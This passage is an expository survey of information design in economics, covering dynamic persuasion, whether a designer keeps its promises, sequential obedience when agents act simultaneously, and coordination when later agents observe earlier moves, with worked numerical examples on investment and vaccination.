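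As the listener becomes fully patient and the number of periods grows, the only remaining constraint is that she must do at least as well on average as she would without information. The designer's average payoff in the example then approaches 0.85, which it can get by recommending action 2 in state 2 and action 1 in every other state. The listener would not follow a recommendation of action 1 in a one-shot game, because it is wrong five times out of seven. But across both recommendations she still matches the state half the time, as she would on her own.

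The analysis is simpler when the state is drawn afresh each period. Li and Lin contrast their model with Ball's (2023), in which the state persists and the two sides are equally patient. When the state persists, any information the designer gives as a reward also informs the listener about later periods, so the designer has less left to promise.

Li and Lin compute the best policy by working backward from the final period, tracking how much better off the designer has promised to make the listener than she would be uninformed. Computation can be much harder in more general problems, where her actions also affect the state. Gan and co-authors show that the best policy against a short-sighted listener can be found in polynomial time, but that even approximating the best policy against a far-sighted one is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. They also give an efficient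 method for designing policies that threaten to withhold future information, though these policies need not be optimal.

### Keeping a worker going

The listener's past effort can also help the designer. In Ely and Szydlowski's *Moving the Goalposts* (2020), the designer knows how long a task will take, but the worker doesn't. The best policy begins with a disclosure that makes her optimistic enough to start. If the task is long, she finds out only once she has done enough of it to make finishing worthwhile.

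Suppose the reward for finishing a task is worth 8 hours of effort, and the task takes 4 hours if easy and 10 if hard. A worker who knows from the start that the task is hard won't begin. But if she learns this after 2 hours, only 8 hours remain, so she may as well finish. She gains 4 hours from an easy task and loses 2 on a hard one, so she is willing to start if the probability that it is easy is at least one third. If only 20 tasks in 100 are easy, the designer can identify 40 of the 80 hard ones at the outset. She starts the remaining 60 and completes them all, including 40 hard tasks that she would have refused under full disclosure.

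The worker has already put in her time when she hears the bad news, so the designer doesn't need to reward her for that time. But she must believe that the opening disclosure is honest. In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) let the designer choose rewards as well as feedback, and also find that it can be best to give the worker no feedback at first.

### Will the designer keep its promise?

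The two-period example above works only if the designer can commit in advance. Once the listener has followed the bad advice in the first period, the designer gets 0.7 in the second by returning to the one-shot optimum, but only 0.55 by keeping its promise. If she refuses the advice, the designer still prefers the one-shot optimum to withholding information, because an uninformed listener picks action 3, which gives the designer nothing. The listener can anticipate this, so she follows the first-period advice only if it is worth following for its own sake, and the designer gets 0.7 in each period.

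Threats to withhold information can be even less believable than this. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (Tang and Subramanian, 2024) gives an example in which the designer tells the listener the state in the first period, and she chooses between an action worth 500 to her and another worth 1. The designer prefers the second by a margin of 0.01. In the next period their interests are identical, and each loses 1,000 if she guesses the state wrong. A committed designer threatens to keep quiet in that period unless she chooses the second action now. She complies because guessing would lose her slightly more on average than she loses by complying. The designer would also lose about 500 by carrying out the threat, which was made to gain only 0.01.

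Tang and Subramanian think designers should not have this power. They argue that a navigation app should not threaten to stop serving drivers who ignore its route. In their model, the designer commits only to its current test and must report the result truthfully. They find equilibria by working backwards from the last period, and show that there is always at least one in which both sides act only on their current beliefs about the state. The designer then cannot punish a refusal as such, and the listener in the example keeps her 500.

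A designer that gives up threats can sometimes still reward the listener by offering a little information in each period. Suppose the listener is waiting to bet on a fair coin toss that has already happened. A correct bet is worth 1, each period of waiting reduces her payoff by 0.1, and the designer wants her to wait as long as possible. The designer can reveal the result with probability 0.2 in each period. Knowing the result raises her expected winnings from 0.5 to 1, so each period's chance of learning it is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which exactly offsets the loss from waiting. If she doesn't learn the result, she is as uncertain as before and the same offer works again. The expected wait is five periods. A promise to reveal the result after five periods would also just make the wait worthwhile, but when the time came the designer would want to delay again. When the offer is made one period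 at a time, she only has to trust the designer for the current period.

Hebert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, find the same pattern in a model of a platform that wants to hold a user's attention. The platform sends rare but decisive signals, and until one arrives the user stays as uncertain as she was at the start. The platform earns as much this way as it could by committing to a plan for the whole period. The designer in the model by Che and colleagues has more trouble because he wants a particular decision and gains nothing from prolonging the conversation itself.

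Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong extend the idea to a wide class of problems in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024). The state is unknown but fixed, the listener decides when to stop and what to do then, and both sides' payoffs can depend on time in any way. A designer that can commit to its future disclosures needs only two kinds of message, "continue" and "stop now and take this action". They show that the designer can also carry out an optimal policy without this commitment. This answers the objection for cases where the listener makes a single irreversible decision. The objection still applies to the two-period example, where the listener chooses a new action in each period and the designer gets its gain before the reward is due.

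Sometimes the designer keeps a promise to disclose because, when the time comes, it wants to disclose. Horner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov in which a firm sells a medical device and a regulator can recall it. Both watch public news about the device's safety and want it off the market if it is unsafe, but the firm would wait longer before withdrawing it. The firm can run a further test and must publish whatever it finds. If the two sides disagree only a little, the firm delays the test until the news is bad enough that a failed test would persuade the firm itself to withdraw the device. It is then willing to run the test in full. Because the regulator knows this, he may wait past the point at which he would otherwise have ordered a recall.

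If the firm and the regulator disagree a lot, the regulator no longer finds it worthwhile to wait for a full test. The firm then releases information in tiny amounts, each just enough to stop him from recalling the device at that moment. This keeps the device on sale for longer, but the regulator is no better off than if the test did not exist. A sender who wants a decision sooner than the listener does is in a weaker position. If the listener expects to hear everything soon, he waits for it, so the sender discloses everything at once and may even wish it had nothing to disclose.

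Reputation could also hold a designer to its word. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) consider a patient designer who meets a new listener in each period and cares whether later listeners will believe it. They find that reputation fully replaces commitment only if later listeners can check perfectly what happened and the best committed policy has no randomness, so that each state always leads to the same message. The prosecutor's policy fails the second condition, because his test flags three in seven innocent defendants at random. A later judge who learns that a flagged defendant was innocent cannot tell whether the test produced that result or the prosecutor made it up.

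## Sequential obedience: the worst-case constraint when agents act simultaneously

A designer can reward compliance with information only if there is a later date at which to disclose it. When several agents act only once and at the same time, the designer can't offer this reward, and simultaneous obedience doesn't rule out a second equilibrium in which nobody complies.

Sequential obedience is the stricter condition that a designer's plan must meet to work even if the agents play the smallest equilibrium. The name is a little misleading because the agents act simultaneously, without seeing each other's actions, and the order exists only in the designer's calculations.

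### An order on paper

To test a plan, the designer lists the agents it wants to comply in each state and puts each list in some order, which may be random. With two agents there are five possible lists: nobody, agent 1 alone, agent 2 alone, 1 before 2, and 2 before 1. What Morris and colleagues call an ordered outcome gives the probability ρ(γ, θ) that the state is θ and the list is γ, for every state and list. Adding the probabilities for lists with the same members gives an ordinary outcome, which records who complies in each state but not the order.

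Let dᵢ(S, θ) be agent i's gain from complying in state θ when the other agents who comply are exactly those in the group S, and let B(i, γ) be the agents who come before i on the list γ. The ordered outcome satisfies sequential obedience if, for every agent i,

Σ ρ(γ, θ) × dᵢ(B(i, γ), θ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states and all lists that include i. An outcome satisfies the condition if at least one way of ordering its lists does. The strict version replaces ≥ with > for every agent who ever appears on a list.

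Sequential obedience has the same form as the ordinary obedience constraint for an agent told to comply, except that the agent counts only those before it rather than everyone else on the list. Under complementarity, an agent gains less from complying when fewer others comply, so sequential obedience is harder to satisfy. The agent doesn't know its place, so the condition averages its gain over the possible positions, and a loss when it comes first can be offset by a gain when it comes last.

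In the three-agent example, "none comply" is the only outcome that passes this test. Along any order of all three agents, the gains are −1, −0.25 and +0.5, which add up to −0.75. The gains add up to −1.25 for a list of two and −1 for a list of one. If a lottery over these lists gave every agent an average gain of at least zero, those averages would also add up to at least zero. That is impossible because every list has a negative total.

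Farhadi and Chli reject one fixed order in this example because the first agent would lose 1. That loss alone wouldn't rule out a random order. Suppose each other complier added 1.25 to an agent's gain instead of 0.75, making the gains −1, +0.25 and +1.5. The first agent would still lose 1, but an agent equally likely to take any position would gain 0.25 on average, and the condition would hold.

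### What the condition guarantees

The main theorem of Morris and colleagues applies to games with finitely many agents, two actions and complementarity in every state. It also requires a "dominance state", possibly a very unlikely one, in which every agent does better by complying even if nobody else does. In such games, when agents play the smallest equilibrium, the designer can get arbitrarily close to an outcome exactly when that outcome satisfies consistency, simultaneous obedience and sequential obedience.

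The qualifier "as close as it likes" is needed because of ties. An agent who is exactly indifferent refuses in the smallest equilibrium, so any outcome the designer can induce exactly must satisfy the strict version. Together with the other two conditions, the strict version is also sufficient if everyone complies with positive probability in the dominance state.

The modified three-agent game shows why the dominance state, in which an agent prefers to comply even if the others don't, matters. If the game's payoffs are certain, "none comply" is still an equilibrium that no message can remove. If there is even a small chance of a dominance state, the designer can use that chance to make all three comply. In the original game, a small chance of such a state would induce only a small amount of compliance.

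Full implementation requires a second condition. Starting from everyone complying, there must be an order in which the agents who should refuse want to drop out. Morris and colleagues show that this condition does not lower the best worst-case payoff for a designer who always prefers more compliance. That payoff is the same whether the designer requires the outcome in the smallest equilibrium or in every equilibrium.

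### Two firms and an uncertain investment

In the paper's main example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 7 for firm 1 and 8 for firm 2. It returns 3 if the other firm invests too, and 9 more if the state is good. Staying out is worth 0, and the two states are equally likely. The designer wants as many firms as possible to invest.

| State | Other firm | Firm 1's gain from investing | Firm 2's gain from investing |
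|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Stays out | −7 | −8 |
| Bad | Invests | −4 | −5 |
| Good | Stays out | +2 | +1 |
| Good | Invests | +5 | +4 |

If the designer disclosed the state, both firms would invest when it was good and neither would when it was bad, so on average one firm would invest.

A designer who only has to satisfy simultaneous obedience can raise the average to 1.9. It always tells firm 1 to invest, so firm 1 learns nothing. It tells firm 2 to invest whenever the state is good and four times in five when it is bad. The obedience sums for "invest" are:

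Firm 1: 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−7) = 0.2

Firm 2: 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × (−5) = 0

When firm 2 hears "stay out", it knows that the state is bad and stays out. Firm 1 always invests and firm 2 invests 90 per cent of the time.

But each firm's willingness to invest depends on what it expects the other to do. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to stay out, investing loses it 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 on average. If firm 2 hears "invest" but expects firm 1 to stay out, investing loses it 3 on average. So there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever invests, and a designer who expects the smallest equilibrium gets nothing from this plan.

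The plan that satisfies sequential obedience is easiest to see with twelve equally likely cases, six good and six bad:

| List | Good cases | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, then firm 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Firm 2, then firm 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 3 |

Each firm now counts on the other only when the other comes first:

Firm 1: 4 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 2 × (−7) + 1 × (−4) = 0

Firm 2: 4 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 2 × (−5) + 1 × (−8) = 0

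Simultaneous obedience holds easily. If both firms invest in all nine cases with a list, firm 1's gains add up to 6 × 5 − 3 × 4 = 18 and firm 2's to 6 × 4 − 3 × 5 = 9. In the other three cases, the firms know that the state is bad and stay out. Both firms therefore invest in nine cases out of twelve, so an average of 1.5 firms invest. The designer can approach this average but not reach it, because the two sums for sequential obedience are exactly zero.

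Firm 1 comes first twice as often as firm 2 because its lower cost means it loses less in that exposed position. If the two orders were equally likely, firm 1's sum would be +4.5 and firm 2's −4.5.

No plan can induce more than 1.5 investments on average, which follows from adding the two firms' gains together. In the good state, the gains total 6 in either order, and since this state has probability one half, it contributes at most 3 to the average total. In the bad state, the gains total −12 if both firms are on the list, or −6 per investment, and a firm alone on the list loses 7 or 8. Each investment in the bad state therefore loses at least 6. Since average losses there can't exceed the 3 gained in the good state, the bad state contributes at most half an investment to the average, and the good state contributes at most one.

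### From best responses to an order

The proof that sequential obedience is necessary lists agents in the order they switch to complying during the search for the smallest equilibrium. Suppose the designer has informed the agents in some way, and the smallest equilibrium gives the outcome it wants. As before, we find this equilibrium by starting with nobody complying and letting agents switch. This time they take turns, and each switches after any message that makes complying strictly profitable given the switches so far. Complementarity means that nobody ever wants to switch back. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) traces this kind of one-directional adjustment back at least to work by Topkis in 1979.

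For each combination of messages, the process produces a list of the agents who end up complying, in the order they switch. When an agent switches, its expected gain is positive even though only the agents before it have switched. The average of this gain over all the messages after which the agent switches is also positive, so the lists satisfy the strict version of sequential obedience.

The rounds are only a way of calculating an equilibrium. An agent who would switch in the fifth round acts at the same moment as one who would switch in the first.

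### How private messages start a contagion

Sufficiency is harder because plain recommendations don't work. Suppose the designer tells both firms "invest" in the nine cases above. Each firm then believes that the state is good with probability 2/3 and knows that the other has heard the same thing. Investing alone would lose firm 1 an average of 1 and firm 2 an average of 2, so "neither invests" is still an equilibrium.

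Morris and colleagues remove it with numbered private messages. To give both firms a strict incentive, the designer first accepts a slightly lower probability, 24 rather than 25 per cent, that the state is bad and both firms are on the list. The reduction comes from the cases in which firm 1 is first. The designer then draws a whole number m (0, 1, 2 and so on) from a distribution so flat that no number has a probability above, say, one in ten thousand. Each firm on the list receives m plus its place, so the first gets m + 1 and the second m + 2. If the list is empty, both firms learn that the state is bad. Finally, in some of the good cases, amounting to 1 per cent of all cases, the designer gives both firms the number 1.

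A firm that receives a 1 is almost certain that the state is good, because the ordinary draws hardly ever produce a 1. It invests regardless of what it expects the other firm to do.

A firm that receives a 2 doesn't know its place. If it is second, the other firm has a 1 and will invest. If it is first, the other firm has a 3 and, in the worst case, stays out. Because m is spread so evenly, the firm learns almost nothing from the 2 about its place or the state, so it weighs the possibilities almost exactly as in the table of lists. Its worst-case expected gain therefore has the same sign as its sequential obedience sum, which the small concession has made positive, so the firm invests.

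A firm with a 3 can now rely on the firms with a 2, a firm with a 4 on those with a 3, and so on without end. Every firm that receives a number therefore invests in every equilibrium, and the average number of investing firms is 1.48. The contagion happens entirely in the firms' reasoning, since no firm sees another invest. Apart from the rare firm with a 1, each firm has to average over both places it could hold.

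The set-aside cases are essential, as another example shows. Two agents face three equally likely states. An agent who complies loses 2 in the first state and gains 1 in the third, whatever the other agent does. In the second state, an agent who complies alone loses 1, but each gains 2 if both comply. Suppose the designer asks for compliance only in the second state. This plan satisfies sequential obedience, since an agent equally likely to be first or second gains 0.5 on average. But agents who are asked to comply then know they are in the second state, where complying alone brings a loss, so it remains an equilibrium for neither to comply. The designer can remove that equilibrium only by also asking for compliance in a few cases of the third state, where the contagion can begin.

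The idea goes back to Rubinstein's "electronic mail game" (1989) and to the literature on global games, in which each player gets a slightly noisy private reading of the state. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that, with very many identical agents, the designer can achieve the best outcome using simple noisy readings of this kind instead of the numbered lists.

### What the designer loses without secrecy

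If the designer could only make public announcements, the two firms would always share the same belief. To rule out the bad equilibrium, the designer would have to make at least one firm willing to invest alone. Firm 1 is willing to do so once the probability of a good state exceeds 7/9, since 7/9 × 2 = 2/9 × 7, and firm 2 then follows. This limits the average to 9/7, or about 1.29.

| Average number of investing firms | Public messages | Private messages |
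|---|---|---|
| If the firms play the designer's preferred equilibrium | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| If the firms play the smallest equilibrium | 1.29 | 1.5 |

The bottom row matters if the agents can talk to each other. Two firms that compared numbers, for example, would soon work out which of them was first. Morris and colleagues show that if a designer fears some of its messages will leak in whatever way hurts it most, it can do no better than a public announcement.

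The scheme also needs enough different messages. In this example, about three per firm are enough if they are chosen carefully. But if "none comply" is a strict equilibrium in every state except the dominance state, and the number of messages has a fixed limit, compliance disappears as the dominance state becomes less and less likely. Long chains also demand a lot of the agents, since a firm that receives a 50 invests only because it trusts 49 earlier steps of reasoning by firms it has never observed.

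With more than two actions, a similar condition is still necessary, but Morris and colleagues leave open whether it is sufficient in general. Without complementarity, they can handle the case where the designer wants everyone to comply in every state. Each agent must then want to comply if the agents before it comply, whatever the agents after it do.

### Potentials and all-or-none outcomes

In the investment example, the two firms' gains add up to the same total whichever firm comes first. When this holds for every group of agents, the game has a potential, which is a number for each state and each group of compliers that rises by exactly an agent's gain when that agent joins the group.

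| Who invests | Potential in the bad state | Potential in the good state |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Firm 1 only | −7 | 2 |
| Firm 2 only | −8 | 1 |
| Both | −12 | 6 |

With a potential, the designer can check sequential obedience without searching for an order. The designer calculates the average potential when everyone follows the recommendations, and again when some agents ignore them and always refuse. Sequential obedience holds exactly when no such refusal raises the average. In the plan with twelve cases, the average is 0 if both firms follow, −0.75 if only firm 1 does, −1.5 if only firm 2 does, and 0 if neither does, so the plan just passes.

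The test is even simpler if the potential is convex, meaning that a group's potential is never more than its proportional share of the potential when everyone complies. The example qualifies because each firm's potential alone is below half the potential when both comply, which is −6 in one state and 3 in the other. It would still qualify if the firms' costs differed by no more than 3, the amount each firm gains from the other's investment. If the agents are identical, complementarity is enough to make the potential convex.

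Morris and colleagues prove that if the potential is convex, and the designer's own payoff is convex in the same sense, some optimal worst-case plan is all-or-none, meaning that in each case either everyone complies or nobody does. Suppose a plan sometimes asks only a third of the agents to comply. The designer can replace each such request with a lottery that asks everyone with probability one third and otherwise asks nobody. By convexity, this lowers neither the average potential nor the designer's payoff. When the potential is convex, sequential obedience requires only that an all-or-none plan have an average potential of at least zero.

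This is surprising when the agents differ. Under simultaneous obedience, the designer's best plan had firm 1 invest alone in some of the bad cases, because firm 1 was more willing to invest than it needed to be. Under sequential obedience, the designer can use this extra willingness to make firm 2 more willing to invest, by putting firm 1 first more often.

The remaining problem has the same form as the prosecutor's, with the potential in place of the judge. The designer asks everyone to comply in every state where full compliance has a positive potential. It then adds bad states, starting with those that reduce the average potential least for each unit of benefit to the designer, until the average falls to zero. In the investment example, the good state adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the average, and each unit of probability in the bad state subtracts 12. Dividing 3 by 12 gives the same 25 per cent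 as before.

The potential also indicates how hard it is to dislodge a bad equilibrium. In the original three-agent game, it is highest when nobody complies, at 0, compared with −1 for one complier, −1.25 for two and −0.75 for all three. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Strict robustness to incomplete information*, show that in games with complementarity, an outcome with a strictly higher potential than any other survives a little uncertainty about payoffs, in the sense that every game close enough to the original has an equilibrium in which that outcome is very likely. They imagine that a hostile designer adds this uncertainty to upset an analyst's prediction. For our three agents, even such a designer could not remove the equilibrium in which almost nobody complies. In the modified game, full compliance has the highest potential, +0.75, and the designer can upset refusal instead.

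The difficulty arises only when actions are complements. On a crowded road, by contrast, each additional driver makes the route less attractive to the others, so drivers who expect everyone to take it tend to avoid it. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) studies games of this kind with so many players that no single one affects the outcome. If the potential is strictly concave, plain recommendations can fully implement essentially any outcome that satisfies obedience.

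### A threshold rule for many agents

Farhadi and Chli turn the condition into an algorithm. Their agents, which could be people, firms or software, all have the same gain from complying: a benefit b that depends on the state, minus a cost c, plus λ times the share of the other agents who comply.

The first formulation of the designer's problem is a linear programme whose unknowns are the probabilities of each ordered list in each state. One set of constraints requires sequential obedience for the agents on the list, and another requires that agents left off the list don't want to comply when everyone on it does. The programme doesn't need any convexity, but it quickly becomes too large. Three agents have 16 possible ordered lists, while ten have almost ten million.

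With identical agents the potential is convex, and if the designer's welfare measure is convex too, the all-or-none result simplifies the computation. The designer scores each state by dividing the potential of full compliance by the welfare that full compliance brings, then sorts the states by score. Starting with the highest-scoring states, it asks everyone to comply until the average potential reaches zero. In the state where that happens, it asks everyone with some probability and otherwise asks nobody. All orders of the agents are equally likely. The computation time depends on the number of states but not on the number of agents.

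In the vaccination example, three agents face two equally likely states. Full vaccination is worth 12 in the high-benefit state and 6 in the low-benefit state.

| Other agents who vaccinate | Gain in the low-benefit state | Gain in the high-benefit state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +0.4 |
| 1 | −0.95 | +0.65 |
| 2 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Total along any order | −2.85 | +1.95 |

The designer recommends vaccination to everyone in the high-benefit state, and does the same in the low-benefit state with probability 1.95/2.85, or about 68 per cent. Expected welfare is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0.684 × 6, or about 8.05. Always recommending vaccination could yield 9 but could also yield 0. The constraints hold with equality, so 8.05 is again a limit, and a cautious designer would recommend vaccination slightly less often in the low-benefit state.

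Farhadi and Chli also find that welfare falls to 0 if the designer announces the same recommendations publicly. An agent who hears "vaccinate" believes the state is high-benefit with probability 0.594 and would lose about 0.17 on average by vaccinating alone. So nobody vaccinates in the smallest equilibrium.

This comparison exaggerates the value of secrecy, because the designer could choose a better public policy. If the designer recommended vaccination just under 40 per cent of the time in the low-benefit state, an agent who heard the recommendation would be willing to vaccinate alone, and the others would follow. Welfare would then be close to 7.2. Private messages yield about 0.85 more welfare than the best public ones.

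In the second case, ten firms decide whether to adopt a technology. The 100 states represent market readiness, from 0.01 to 1. As readiness rises, b increases from 0.5 to 2 and λ from 0.1 to 0.8. With a cost of 2, the designer following the threshold rule recommends adoption to all firms when readiness is above 0.56, and with probability 0.24 when it is exactly 0.56. A designer who checked only simultaneous obedience would recommend adoption from about 0.28 upwards, and would get no adoption in the smallest equilibrium.

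These numbers, however, narrowly violate the paper's assumption that there is a dominance state, in which a firm gains by adopting even if no other firm does. Even at full readiness, b only equals the cost, so a firm that adopts alone never gains. "Nobody adopts" is therefore an equilibrium whatever the designer discloses, and the contagion cannot start. The threshold of 0.56 is still approximately right if there is also a small chance of a dominance state.

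### Is the order a rollout?

Farhadi and Chli present their ordered lists as disclosure in stages, such as "staggered rollouts where only some agents are informed first". Morris and colleagues state in their 2022 draft that "there is no physical sequentiality in our problem", and refer to Doval and Ely's work for games in which agents actually move in order. The theorem that Farhadi and Chli rely on supports Morris and colleagues' reading.

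In an actual vaccination campaign, sending the invitations privately would not remove the equilibrium in which nobody vaccinates. The designer invites either all three agents or none, so anyone with an invitation knows that the others have one too, and the agents' beliefs are the same as after a public announcement. To remove that equilibrium, the designer needs something like the numbered messages, which tie each agent's reasoning to that of the agents just before it while hiding the agent's place in the sequence.

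After an invitation, an agent who counts only on its predecessors expects to lose 0.17 in first place, break even in second and gain 0.17 in third. Sequential obedience holds because these payoffs average to zero for an agent who doesn't know its place. A real rollout could easily reveal that place, for example if the invitations carried dates or if it was widely known that one district went first. Agents in first place would then know that they expected to lose 0.17, and the average would no longer describe their choice.

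If later agents can see what earlier ones did, the first agent has a reason to comply that sequential obedience leaves out, because its choice may lead the others to comply too. In the model of *Informational Puts* (2024), where agents get chances to act over time and share the same public information, the gap between the best and worst equilibrium can disappear.

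## When later agents see who complied

Suppose the three agents actually act one after another. Each moves once, in an order everyone knows, and sees all earlier actions before choosing. As before, an agent who refuses gets 0, and one who complies gets −1, −0.25 or +0.5, depending on whether none, one or both of the others have complied by the end.

### Three agents, solved from the end

We can find agent 1's choice by working backward from agent 3. If both others have complied, agent 3 complies because doing so gains it 0.5. Otherwise it refuses, because complying would lose it 0.25 if only one other has complied and 1 if neither has.

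Agent 2 can anticipate how agent 3 will respond. If agent 1 has complied, agent 2 can get agent 3 to comply by complying too, which gives agent 2 a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. If agent 1 has refused, agent 3 will refuse whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 would lose 1 by complying. Agent 1 therefore gets 0.5 if it complies and 0 if it refuses, so it complies.

Full compliance is the only subgame-perfect outcome. The designer achieves this only by letting later agents see earlier agents' actions, since there is no information about payoffs to disclose. When the same agents acted simultaneously, no message could remove the equilibrium in which nobody complies, and full compliance did not satisfy sequential obedience.

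| Agent | Others it counts on under sequential obedience | Gain | Others it counts on in an observed order | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Second | 1 | −0.25 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Third | 2 | +0.5 | 2 | +0.5 |

Under sequential obedience, an agent can count only on its predecessors to comply. When later agents observe earlier actions, an early agent can also count on the successors who comply because of its own action.

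"None comply" is still a Nash equilibrium of the observed game, but it requires agent 2 or agent 3 to plan to refuse after all its predecessors have complied, even though it would gain 0.5 by complying. Subgame perfection rules this out for the same reason it rules out the shop's ruinous price war.

The argument works for any number of agents in any order, provided that a refuser always gets 0 and each agent strictly gains when everyone complies. The last agent complies if all the others have. The one before it knows this, so it complies if all its predecessors have, and so on back to the first. When payoffs are certain, strict simultaneous obedience is therefore enough to make everyone comply.

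An organiser pays nothing if the agents can watch each other, so one measure of what observation is worth is how much the organiser would have to pay if they couldn't. Morris and colleagues relate sequential obedience to "divide and conquer" contracts, which pay agents enough that each joins even if only its predecessors do. If the agents chose simultaneously but were assigned a fixed order, the organiser would have to pay our first agent slightly more than 1 and the second slightly more than 0.25. If the order were random and there were a small chance of a dominance state, slightly more than 0.25 each would be enough, or 0.75 in total.

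Letting agents see earlier choices also removes the need for secrecy in the vaccination example, where three agents face a high-benefit or a low-benefit state. Suppose the designer publicly recommends vaccination always in the high state and 99 per cent of the time in the low state. An agent who has seen the other two vaccinate gains 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.495 × 0.9, which is just above zero, so it vaccinates too, and the earlier agents can rely on that. Expected welfare is 8.97. With simultaneous choices and worst-case play, the designer could get about 8.05 using private messages and 7.2 using public ones. Showing agents their place in the order would undo the private scheme but does not harm this sequential one.

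### Two firms and a private recommendation

In the investment example, the designer also has information about the state to disclose. Investing has a cost of 7 for firm 1 and 8 for firm 2. Each firm earns 3 more if the other invests and 9 more if the state is good, and the good and bad states are equally likely. Firm 1 moves first, with no information. Firm 2 sees what firm 1 did and receives a private recommendation, which is always "invest" in the good state and is "invest" with probability 4/5 in the bad state.

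If firm 1 has invested, firm 2 exactly breaks even by following a recommendation to invest. To break the tie, the designer lowers the frequency in the bad state from 80 to 79 per cent. Weighting firm 2's gains by their probabilities then gives

0.5 × 4 + 0.395 × (−5) = 0.025,

so it strictly prefers to invest. If firm 1 has stayed out, firm 2 would lose about 3 on average by following the same recommendation, so it stays out as well. Firm 1 knew nothing about the state when it moved, so firm 2 has no reason to revise its view of the state after either action.

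Firm 1 now knows that firm 2 will follow the recommendation if firm 1 invests. Its expected gain is

0.5 × 5 + 0.395 × (−4) + 0.105 × (−7) = 0.185,

or 0.2 in the limit as the frequency goes back up to 80 per cent. It invests. The average number of investing firms is 1.895, and the designer can bring it as close to 1.9 as it likes. This is the figure the designer could previously reach only if the firms happened to play its preferred equilibrium. When they acted simultaneously and played the smallest one, the limit was 1.5.

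The order in which the firms move matters. Firm 2 would not invest first without information, because it would expect to lose 0.5 even if firm 1 were sure to follow. The designer could give firm 2 its recommendation before it moves, but firm 1 would then learn the recommendation by watching. If firm 2 stayed out, firm 1 would know that the state was bad and would stay out too. Both firms would invest in 90 per cent of cases, for an average of 1.8 investments, and no other disclosure rule does better when firm 2 moves first. The firm that needs no persuading should therefore go first, because its action reveals nothing about the state.

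### The general theorem

Doval and Ely (2020), in *Sequential Information Design*, set up the framework for problems like this one, in which the agents' information and the order of moves can vary. They characterise the outcomes that can arise in at least one equilibrium of at least one such game. A designer who worries about bad equilibria also needs to know what other equilibria that game has.

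Sato (2022), in *Robust Implementation in Sequential Information Design under Supermodular Payoffs and Objective*, studies a designer who chooses the order of moves along with the information, and who expects the agents to play whichever equilibrium is worst for the designer. Sato proves that the designer can then guarantee in every equilibrium the best outcome it could get in some equilibrium. This outcome is essentially the best one that obedience allows when everyone acts at once. For the two firms, that is an average of 1.9.

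The designer does no better than the simultaneous optimum by having the agents act in order, because simultaneous obedience already lets each agent assume that all the others will follow their recommendations. Acting in order gives the agents a reason to believe this assumption.

The theorem assumes that both the agents' payoffs and the designer's have complementarity, that there are dominance states, and that the agents have an outside option, meaning a choice whose payoff doesn't depend on anyone else. Neither of the calculations above used a dominance state. The three-agent example doesn't have one, and agent 1 instead has a reason to comply because doing so may bring in successors. In a contagion, a dominance state gives the first agent its reason to comply.

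As *Informational Puts* points out, Sato's designer can also decide what agents learn about past moves, so it isn't limited to an order in which every move is observed. Our examples leave out this option, which could help when an early agent's action would reveal too much, as firm 2's did.

### Agents who choose when to move

The idea that moving in sequence can solve a coordination problem is older than information design. Gale (1995), in *Dynamic coordination games*, credits it to Bryant and cites Rauch for applying it to the location of cities and industries. Gale notes that if players move in a fixed order, the result "follows trivially by backward induction". His model is harder to solve because players choose when to move, and each would like someone else to go first.

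In Gale's model, each player can invest once, at any date, and cannot undo it. Investing has a fixed cost and then yields revenue every period, and this revenue rises with the share of players who have invested so far. Everyone sees all past investments. Our three agents fit this model if complying costs 1 and then yields 0.075 per period for each other agent who has complied. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 0.075 per period forever is worth 0.75, so the total payoffs from complying are −1, −0.25 and +0.5 with zero, one and two other compliers, as before.

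All three agents do best if they all comply on the first date, and that is an equilibrium. But in another equilibrium all three wait until the third date, which reduces each agent's payoff from 0.5 to 0.405. If one of them instead complies on the first date, each of the remaining two prefers the other to go next. An agent that complies alone on the second date gets 0.425, because it spends one period with a single partner, whereas each gets 0.45 if both wait until the third date. So both still comply on the third date, and the agent that complied first has incurred its cost two periods early and gets only 0.215.

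If the periods are longer, so that the discount factor is 0.8 and the revenue per period is correspondingly higher, an agent who complies first and waits two periods for the others gets 0.64 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.04. There is then an equilibrium in which nobody ever complies, even though everyone can see everything and all three would gain by complying together.

Gale's theorems generalise both cases. In the first, the number of players is fixed, and all equilibria converge to immediate investment as the players' reaction time shrinks. The proof uses backward induction on the number of players who have already invested. Once enough have invested, the rest follow immediately. The player whose investment would bring the total to that number can therefore count on a quick response, and so can the player before it. The second theorem holds the reaction time fixed and establishes that some equilibria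 have a delay that grows in proportion to the number of players. With enough players, there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests.

The delay also disappears if revenue in each period depends on how many players will have invested by the next one, as when a factory takes a period to build. Going first then costs nothing, because followers invest before the revenue begins, and Gale shows that everyone invests immediately in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. He points out that a government could therefore speed up investment by taxing away all revenue from the first period after an investment. The tax would make investing less profitable, but it would also remove the gain from waiting, which is what determines when a player invests.

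The designer may need more than visible actions. The guarantee in the three-agent example also depended on each agent having a single turn, with no chance to let the next one go first.

### When observation defeats the designer

So far, an agent who refused got 0 whatever the others did. Now suppose each agent loses 1 for every other agent who complies, whether or not it complies itself. Flood walls along a river are a rough example. Each wall pushes water onto the neighbours and makes it more worthwhile for them to build their own.

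| Other agents who comply | Payoff from complying | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.25 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2 |

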